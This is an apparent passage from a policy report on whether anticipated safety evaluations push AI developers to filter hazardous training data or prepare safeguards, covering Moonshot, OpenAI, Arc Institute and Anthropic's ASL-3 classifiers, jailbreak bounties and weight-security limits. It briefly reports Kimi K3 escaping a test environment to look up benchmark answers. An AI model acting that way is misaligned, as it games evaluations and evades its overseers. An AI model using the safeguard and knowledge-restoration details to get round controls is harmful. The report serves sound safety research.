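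This method handles missing labels better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters have specialised in a subject, they also store most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with the aim of removing its Spanish. The training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model's Spanish was about as good as an ordinary model's would be after training on one million tokens of Spanish.

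On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology to restore that knowledge, the same as for a strict filter and seven times as many as for RMU. The main drawback was that the model learned general knowledge about 6% less efficiently.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects at once with a method they call GRAM. They added separate modules to the model for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. Text on virology always trained the virology module and only sometimes trained the rest of the model. Because a developer can keep or delete each module independently, a single training run gives 16 possible models.

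In a test on a model with 800 million parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. Producing the five versions of the model that the researchers compared took five training runs with filtering but only one with GRAM, with almost no loss of general ability. The two methods also held up about equally well when an attacker fine-tuned the model on roughly half a million tokens. That attack was weak, using less than 1% of the tokens Shilov and colleagues used to restore the knowledge in their model.

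GRAM did better than filtering when half of the labels were missing. Without its module, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. A developer that used GRAM with poor labels would therefore weaken an ability but leave much of it intact.

If GRAM works in large models, responding to a gate during training could cost a developer much less, because it could still sell the dual-use knowledge to customers it trusts. An open-weight developer could delete the modules that hold this knowledge before publishing the weights.

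But the company would still have built the dangerous model. Until someone deletes the module, a thief who stole the weights would get the dangerous knowledge too, whereas a filtered model would contain much less of it. A closed developer that keeps the complete version is doing something closer to limiting access than to filtering, and it would need strong security for that version. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

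### What the developer gives up

Screening the data is a minor expense. O'Brien and colleagues ran their whole filter in about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $11,500 at the $4 per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A developer screens each document once, whatever the model's size, so screening is a smaller share of the budget for a bigger model. The experiments needed to design a good filter are a larger burden. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes them as potentially expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

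The loss of useful ability varies with what the developer removes:

| Material removed | Side effects |
|---|---|
| Text on CBRN weapons (Chen and colleagues) | No significant loss at the chosen cutoff |
| Documents with at least two biothreat terms (O'Brien and colleagues) | No apparent loss outside biology |
| Medical tokens (Rathi and Radford) | Slight loss in biology |
| Wikipedia's biology articles (Shilov and colleagues) | Some loss in medicine, chemistry and environmental science |
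| Viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | Almost none on other proteins |

Filtering seems to have the fewest drawbacks when it removes specialised technical knowledge that few customers need and that appears in recognisable documents, such as details of how to make and spread a biological weapon. A general-purpose chatbot could lose these details without most users noticing. A wider filter that also removes virology or medicine does more harm, because the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and treat patients. A company that sells to drug developers would lose much more from a wide filter than one that sells writing tools.

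A narrow filter may not do enough. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering can build durable protection when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche topic. Proteins are a partial exception. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing 42 times as many sequences had about 1.6 times the effect and did almost no additional harm to the model's performance on other proteins. With text, the developer may have to choose between a filter that achieves little and one that does a lot of harm to the model's other abilities.

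Cyberattack skills are probably among the hardest to remove without weakening a model's other abilities. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or to exploit it, and much of that knowledge comes from learning to program. Roland and colleagues separated cybersecurity from general ability, but their cybersecurity data was about 40 million tokens of research papers. They measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into a computer. Their result doesn't show that a developer could remove hacking skills from a strong programming model without weakening its programming.

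Filtering also works poorly against bad behaviour that doesn't depend on special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which filtering toxic or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. They suspect that a model needs some familiarity with such behaviour to avoid it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

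Researchers have not published a test of any of this on a frontier model. Such a test is difficult because it requires an unfiltered twin for comparison, which would double the cost of the most expensive training runs and would be the dangerous model the developer was trying not to build. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from small models, and the trends might not hold. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through the filter, or work it out from harmless science. Rathi and Radford warn that, for the first of these reasons, filtering could become less effective again at some larger size.

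Later stages of training add more uncertainty. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether such training would strengthen or erode the separation between their modules. Developers also train commercial models to reason at length and use search tools, which could help them make up for missing knowledge. None of these experiments compared filtered and unfiltered models on the kind of evaluation that decides whether a company may release a model, so they don't show how often filtering would turn a failure into a pass.

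## Hazardous material left out of training

The experiments on small models show that a developer can leave hazardous knowledge out of training, but not that any company has done so because it expected a safety evaluation. To attribute an omission to an expected evaluation, an observer has to know what the developer removed, what reason it gave, and whether it could foresee the evaluation when it chose the data. The developer may have had other motives, and the model may still have the dangerous ability. Developers rarely disclose enough to settle all these questions. The fullest public account comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models.

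### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3, the company's July model, with much more computation spent on post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data (mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both for the open-weight release and kept general programming tasks.

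Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It had three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for these models and for an open-weight rival:

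| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

Without the removals, the additional training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, but it fails 19% of tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. Because both versions score highly, the test may understate the difference between them. A patient attacker can also make more than three attempts.

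The removals came late in the model's training. Kimi K3.1 Pro builds on Kimi K3, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its pretraining data. Outsiders can't judge how much that was, because Moonshot has not disclosed the data. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot released the weights on 4 November under a licence that allows users to modify and fine-tune the model. Someone with suitable security exercises and enough hardware for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters could therefore try to add the training that Moonshot left out.

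### Whether Moonshot had a gate in view

According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot's reason was that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier adds that Moonshot judged that the released model was behind closed models that had been available for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as those checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber abilities should spread gradually.

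A company that follows a rule like this makes its own decisions depend on test results, and here a result does seem to have changed what Moonshot trained on. It isn't clear whether Moonshot adopted the rule before it saw the results or wrote it later to explain a decision made for other reasons. The order of events also looks more like detecting a dangerous ability than deterring its development. Moonshot noticed the ability growing in its own model, traced the cause, and trained the released version differently. It also trained the more dangerous version, which someone could have stolen.

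The rule is relative, so it allows more dangerous models as rivals improve. This helps explain why such a modest reduction could be enough. The removals moved Kimi K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. They would have made no difference to the outcome if Moonshot had instead promised to keep its model below a fixed score of, say, 50%.

Moonshot also knew that outsiders would test its models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how a British and an American government body jointly tested the July model while Moonshot was preparing to publish the weights. Neither body could stop a Chinese company from publishing them, but a bad result could still embarrass Moonshot or strengthen the case for sanctions.

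The company had other reasons to appear careful. In July, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, Kimi K3 drew criticism for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The removals also seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, though Moonshot has not reported the unfiltered version's score.

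### China's draft export controls came too late

On 16 October, a week before the release, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict AI tools that find software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies had to start registering the listed exports immediately, before the ministries settled the final list.

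The published draft cannot have led Moonshot to change its training. A week is too short to find the source of an ability in a model of this size, remove the data, repeat the training and test the result. Moonshot may have heard about the plans earlier, or guessed that Beijing would become stricter about hacking tools, but there is no public evidence of either.

The draft could influence later models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any one of three thresholds:

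- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training, about five times the most that any released Chinese model is thought to have used
- at least 2 trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 exceeds
- a place among the world's ten best on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Filtering hazardous data would not make any of the three easier to avoid. A developer could avoid the second by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects that some might try. Only the separate rules on malicious code and software flaws give a company a reason to weaken a model's hacking skills, and only if officials apply them to general-purpose models as well as specialised tools.

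The draft also gives developers a reason to publish their weights before the controls take effect, because technology that is already public would be exempt. Moonshot doesn't appear to have rushed. It allowed 12 days between releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing the weights, about the same as the 11 days it had planned for Kimi K3 in July. But another company could cut short its safety work to publish in time, which would defeat the purpose of a gate.

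Even the finished rules may be lenient towards open models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences and could go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. If that applies to a model with strong hacking skills, its developer would face some paperwork but little risk of refusal.

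Z.ai, another Chinese company, faced a similar decision two months before Moonshot. It said the hacking skills of its GLM-5.3 model had advanced faster than expected during post-training. It published the weights two weeks after the model's August release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation then found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model it had evaluated for cyber capability. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to a limited group. Z.ai worked under the same government and many of the same commercial pressures as Moonshot, so those pressures alone don't reliably lead companies to limit their models' hacking skills.

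### OpenAI reused an old filter

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology. It reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, a closed model it had released the year before.

OpenAI had good reason to expect that safety evaluations could block the release of its gpt-oss models, because its Preparedness Framework already had thresholds for biological and cyber capabilities. In July 2025, it postponed the release to run more safety tests. In one set of tests, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version did not reach the framework's High level in either field.

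The result is more direct evidence about the danger than a test of the unaltered model would be, because altering the model imitates what an attacker can do. But it doesn't show how much difference the filter made. The model might have stayed below the threshold without it, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical unfiltered model.

The filter's history also makes the gate a less likely cause. OpenAI had already built the filter for GPT-4o, a closed model, with the general stated purpose of making the model safer. The plan to publish weights may have made OpenAI more determined to keep the filter, but reusing one that already works takes little effort. A company worried about bad publicity or lawsuits would probably have done the same without any evaluation ahead. A stricter filter for gpt-oss than for GPT-4o would be much stronger evidence of an anticipatory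 effect, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it made the filter stricter.

### Why Anthropic came to prefer classifiers

The case that would best fit the theory comes from a comment on an online forum. The commenter wrote that Anthropic filtered some CBRN material out of Claude Opus 4's training data to keep the model below the ASL-3 threshold, but that the model did not end up conclusively below it. According to the commenter, Anthropic then studied whether filtering could keep more capable models under the threshold and decided that it would have to remove too much biology and chemistry. Anthropic is not known to have confirmed the claims about Opus 4, which it released in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards.

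If the comment is right, a published safety requirement changed what Anthropic trained on, but the change didn't achieve its purpose. Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, so a filter that left the model's safety in doubt didn't help the company meet the requirement.

An early 2026 post on X by Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, supports part of this story. Wei wrote that the company had looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit. Wei did not mention Opus 4 or the threshold in the post.

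According to Wei, the main attraction of filtering is that jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if the model doesn't know anything dangerous. But removing only material directly about these weapons had a relatively small effect on what the models could do. This is consistent with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which filtering reduced an already small margin over guessing by a third. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei expected that more research could improve them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei was not sure the reduction in risk would be worth that loss.

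Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models rely more on research with tools and less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried filtering that kind of data too, but this did not give it enough assurance against misuse. It preferred classifiers because it can update them against new jailbreaks and adapt them to other threats. Wei thought filtering might still suit material with few beneficial uses, such as research papers on how developers try to control their AI systems.

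A researcher who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that accounts like this are useful but that the field needs more evidence before it decides for or against filtering. Wei had not said how much dangerous ability fell compared with related useful knowledge, or whether Anthropic used a simple list of banned terms or a filter with several stages. It was also unclear whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, a step that had prevented most of the side effects in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments. Wei also had not said whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, or whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

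The researcher also questioned whether everyone needs the same model. A company could sell a filtered model to almost all of its customers, then train a copy on the removed material for registered users such as biologists. This would reduce the loss to science that worried Wei, but the company would have to guard the complete version, as it would with removable modules.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different kinds of developer. Wei was explaining the choice of a company that keeps its weights private and can monitor how people use its models. The researcher accepted that such a company can reasonably debate the trade-off, but pointed out that an open-weight developer has no comparable protection. In the worked example of deterrence, too, the closed developer built safeguards and the open-weight developer filtered once the gate was credible enough.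 Wei's account shows that Anthropic compared the two options and rejected filtering largely because of its drawbacks, though it doesn't show that the gate caused that choice.

The objection about tools is the hardest for supporters of filtering to answer. If an AI agent can find and understand the missing information online, a developer needs a way to stop it from using that information, and a safeguard that reliably does this may make filtering unnecessary. But the objection is weaker for information that is hard to find, and Wei's claim that tools will matter more is a prediction about future models.

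### A reduction in hacking skills at Anthropic

Anthropic has confirmed that it tried to limit a different kind of ability, cyber capabilities, in Claude Opus 4.7. When it released the model, it wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" these capabilities during training, meaning that it tried to lower them more than the model's other skills. It did not say whether it had filtered data, changed the reinforcement learning or used some other method.

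A week earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would limit access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and would first test new cyber safeguards on weaker models. Opus 4.7 was the first of these. Safeguards that may not work are safer to test on a model with weaker hacking skills, so the release plan gave Anthropic a reason to limit those skills in Opus 4.7. A release plan can have this effect even without a formal threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks and only listed them as a capability to investigate.

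It isn't possible to tell how well the attempt worked, because Opus 4.7 had weaker cyber capabilities than Mythos Preview but was also less capable in general. Anthropic's word "experimented" suggests the company was still learning whether the approach was practical.

### A biology model without human viruses

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, excluded a more clearly defined category of data from Evo 2, an open-weight model that it released with several universities in 2025. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences instead of text. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. They said the exclusion was for safety, since a model trained on human viruses might help someone design a more dangerous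 virus.

The omission worked as intended on the original model, which predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly and could not usefully predict how mutations affect human viral proteins. Leaving out the data also kept useful related abilities intact. Later in 2025, researchers used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. Such viruses could one day help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

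Users can add the missing data to Evo 2, as they can with other open-weight models. James Black and colleagues fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model then got better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. It also gained a weak ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape the immune system, scoring 0.6 where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

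Evo 2 did not have to pass an evaluation before release. While the developers were training it, a US executive order called for reports on biological models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but the order did not make release depend on a test result, and President Trump revoked it a month before Evo 2 came out. The same group had already left these viruses out of the first Evo model. Professional norms therefore explain the omission better than a required evaluation does. Biologists have argued for decades about which experiments are too dangerous to perform or publish, and leaving out these viruses let the developers avoid such a dispute with little harm to the research they cared about.

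### A gate that inspects the training data

Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities before offering its public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion. The rules also cover training data directly, so they don't have to rely on developers working out from test results how to choose better data.

Officials published a technical standard for these assessments in 2024. It required developers to check each source before collecting from it and to reject the source if more than 5% of its content was illegal or harmful under Chinese rules. Developers had to check the material again after collecting it. Reviewers would read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole collection, and at least 96% had to be acceptable. The finished model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample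 of test questions and refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. A national standard replaced this document in November 2025.

Developers can foresee such a gate in detail, and a company that fails it can't legally offer the service. In the deterrence formula, P(tested) and q are both high. This is probably the strongest example of an expected evaluation affecting pretraining data, but proving how much data companies removed because of it would require their own records.

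However, the standard mostly covered other kinds of harm. Its list of risks began with content that challenges the state or socialist values, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A developer could meet the limits on sources and still train on a lot of technical material about biology or hacking, as Moonshot's experience suggests. The limits also applied to the share of unacceptable content in a source, so a source with 4% could pass, and a model can learn from that 4%.

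It is also unclear how much forbidden knowledge the filters keep out of the models. In 2025, the American company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 model on about 40,000 examples to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and the altered model answered them readily. It may have already known the facts and only learned to stop refusing, or it may have learned some of them from the new examples. If it already knew them, DeepSeek's model had met the evaluation's requirements mainly through its behaviour rather than through gaps in its knowledge.

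### Whether open-weight developers filter more

Open-weight developers should have more reason to filter than closed ones, and the known cases give this prediction some support:

| Case | Weights | Gate the developer could foresee | Other motive that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Its own rule on release, of uncertain date | Pressure from Washington, earlier bad publicity |
| gpt-oss | Open | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | An existing filter was cheap to reuse |
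| Evo 2 | Open | None that could block release | Scientific norms |
| GPT-4o | Closed | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if the filter came after it | General policy on harmful content |
| Claude Opus 4 (unconfirmed) | Closed | ASL-3 threshold | Reducing misuse in general |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (method undisclosed) | Closed | Its own plan for releasing cyber skills | Testing new safeguards more safely |

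All three open-weight developers in the table have said they removed hazardous material, while among the closed models only GPT-4o is confirmed to have been trained on filtered data. But OpenAI used the same filters for its open-weight and closed models, and Z.ai released a model with strong hacking skills without announcing any similar removal. The sample is also far too small to show how common filtering is, and it contains only developers that chose to discuss filtering, which may differ from the rest.

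Secrecy currently makes a proper count impossible. NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K3 for its customers, lists the size of the model's training data and Moonshot's collection and labelling methods as undisclosed. Even Moonshot, which gave the most detailed account of one filter, has kept the rest of its data private. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies have the money to filter, but "who knows if they do it". Biderman said they hide the details of pretraining from competitors and also fear copyright claims.

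This secrecy could bias the evidence in either direction. A closed developer may filter heavily and never mention it, because an announcement would invite questions about the rest of the data. Another company may advertise a filter that removes very little. Advertised filters are easier to check when the weights are open, since outsiders can measure whether the model predicts hazardous text unusually badly compared with harmless text on related subjects. They can't easily do this with a closed model, which may refuse to produce hazardous information it learned in training.

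Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, for a comparison like the one Moonshot published between versions of a model trained with and without the hazardous material. The comparison would show how much ability a filter removes, but not why the developer used it.

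## Safeguards built before a model was shown to need them

Anthropic decided against filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its training data, but it worked extensively on safeguards. Early work on safeguards is easier to trace than choices about training data, because Anthropic published its plans, its test results and a description of what it built. Its preparation for ASL-3 is the clearest known case of a developer acting on a safety evaluation before it had the result.

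### Acting before the result

By October 2024, Anthropic was already building the safeguards its policy would require for a model past the first CBRN threshold. Every Claude model was still running under the lighter ASL-2 protections. The plan had four layers: access rules that vary with the customer, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers that search them afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks. The system Anthropic launched seven months later included all four.

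Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model was far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to launch under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), but it had improved on some tasks that stand in for making a biological weapon. The company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. After the launch, it decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the protections became mandatory, and it expected to have to revise the first version of them.

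Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. It wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model required them, and that it might remove or adjust them if it found they were unnecessary. Anthropic presented the launch as a precaution, but by then its own policy left it little choice, because it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold. Its earlier decision to prepare the safeguards was voluntary. Without that preparation, it would probably have had to delay Opus 4 while it finished them.

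### A trial that left the question open

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes the most direct test of the danger, a trial with human participants. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio between these averages the uplift, which was 2.53 for Opus 4.

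Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. The groups were small, and each average had a stated uncertainty of 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 2.8.

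The trial could also raise doubts about the model much more easily than it could confirm them. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift ratio of only 4, short of 5. Opus 4 did not meet Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, either. All the participants made critical errors, with or without Claude.

Other tests gave mixed results:

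| Test | Level of concern | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8, significant risk from 5 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| First long virology task | Below 0.5 rules out ASL-3, above 0.8 indicates it | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second long virology task | Same | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
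| Designing viral DNA that evades screening | Full success with at least one virus | None | None |

Scores alone did not decide the safety level of either Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 passed the upper limit on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Sonnet 4, a smaller model launched at the same time, scored between the two limits on both virology tasks, a range in which the rules called for more evaluation. Anthropic released it under ASL-2, partly because Deloitte's experts found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly less capable than Opus 4.

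Further research did not settle whether the risk was high. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that it was, after nine months of effort that included a well-funded randomised trial. A developer that waited for such evidence before building safeguards would not have built them by then.

Opus 4 may never have needed its safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports Anthropic's later statement that Opus 4 was not capable enough to give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research. The ASL-3 threshold concerns people with only basic training, so the statement doesn't settle whether the model had passed it. Anthropic added that its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work and need tighter rules. If the danger arose only with those models,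 the company already had a working system in place.

### What Anthropic built

The main protection was a set of classifiers, themselves large language models, that read what users sent and what Claude wrote back. To make them, Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but were relevant to weapons. It then had AI generate example conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers to block the harmful ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

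Anthropic's advisers thought that an AI model would increase the danger most by helping someone through a long, multi-step process. The company therefore focused its classifiers on "universal" jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past the protections on question after question. The classifiers were not meant to stop someone from getting a single well-known fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

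Anthropic also offered outsiders substantial rewards for reporting such jailbreaks. Before the launch, it ran this bug bounty with the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let it find weaknesses in them while the model was safe enough without them. Vetted organisations could get exemptions from some of the blocking, on condition that Anthropic kept monitoring their use.

Anthropic combined more than 100 security controls to protect the weights from theft. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers could run only approved software. A less common measure limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit makes them slow to steal. If they took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, giving the company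 time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them over time.

When Anthropic repeated the biology questions from its standard set of harmful prompts with the classifiers switched on, the classifiers blocked every harmful answer. These were simple requests, so the result is weak evidence about determined attackers. The bug bounty and other adversarial testing found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had found ways to fix.

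Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it launched Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Both this change and its early preparation helped the company to be ready on time.

None of these safeguards changed what Opus 4 learned. Much like the closed developer in the worked example, Anthropic kept the capability and made sure protections would be ready when it showed up in the test.

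### How the policy changed work inside Anthropic

Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks for the particular uses its classifiers target. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to achieve this resistance.

In Karnofsky's account, the policy had a larger effect on coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and run them smoothly and cheaply. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that offer Claude on their own platforms to apply the same rules. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer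 met regularly with the departments involved. He expects that without the policy, some teams would have treated the work as a priority and others would not, leaving the protections weak.

This differs somewhat from the deterrence formula, in which a developer prepares because it expects a loss if it fails. Karnofsky thinks the policy was effective mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the company had publicly declared a goal and that its leaders supported it. An employee whose decision endangered the goal would meet resistance and might have to justify the decision to senior managers. If Karnofsky is right, a policy can change a company's behaviour even when few people there expect a pause, but only if its leaders want the goal met.

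Publishing an account of the safeguards had a similar effect. In a report for its board and the public, Anthropic argued that it met the ASL-3 standard for deployed models. Karnofsky says that when staff later considered changing the classifiers or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the decision in the next update.

Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security work faster and to pay more attention to protecting model weights. He thinks the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable use of effort, but he isn't sure the weights deserved so much of it. He worries that Anthropic neglected many small, less exciting improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

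Employees also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from technically skilled colleagues with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the limits on outgoing data.

The policy stopped being an effective motivator at the later levels. Staff generally understood these levels to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky concluded that a target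 motivates a company best when it is ambitious but achievable. The formula leads to the same conclusion, since a developer has no reason to start on a response that would hurt it more than the loss it would prevent.

Karnofsky's account is valuable because he saw these decisions from the inside, but he is not neutral. He helped design the original policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the company's policy, and then led its rewrite. This gave him reasons to credit the old policy with some success and to find fault with the parts he replaced. He does admit some things that don't help his case, such as that he is quite uncertain whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the effort it received.

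There is also no comparison group, and Anthropic had other reasons to prevent its model from helping with a biological attack, including its reputation and the views of its own staff. The dates show that it prepared before it had the evaluation results, but not how much of that preparation the policy caused.

OpenAI made a similar choice soon afterwards. In June 2025, it said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level for biology in its Preparedness Framework. In July, it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, with the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Because OpenAI also had a published threshold, its example can't show how much of the choice was due to such thresholds and how much to a concern both companies shared. OpenAI's pause in its work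 on Astra in August 2026 is a weaker example of early preparation, because the company had already found that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyberattack skill.

Google DeepMind also warned in 2025 that future revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach a threshold. Such a warning gives a company time to prepare, but it is weaker evidence that expected evaluations change what developers do than safeguards finished before the result would be.

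### Capabilities that Anthropic trained and then restricted

Anthropic's preparations did not lead it to avoid dangerous capabilities in general. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed "a striking leap" over its previous best model on many benchmarks. Anthropic judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for a general release and instead offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

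Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, so training Mythos Preview did not cross one. Anthropic still had every reason to expect that such a model would be hard to release. It went ahead because a developer that keeps its model weights private can decide after training who may use a capability, and the model's cyber capabilities were valuable to defenders as well as attackers.

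Anthropic has since made this its usual way of releasing its strongest models. It describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a few trusted partners. Anthropic gave vetted individuals and organisations access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. In November 2026 it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

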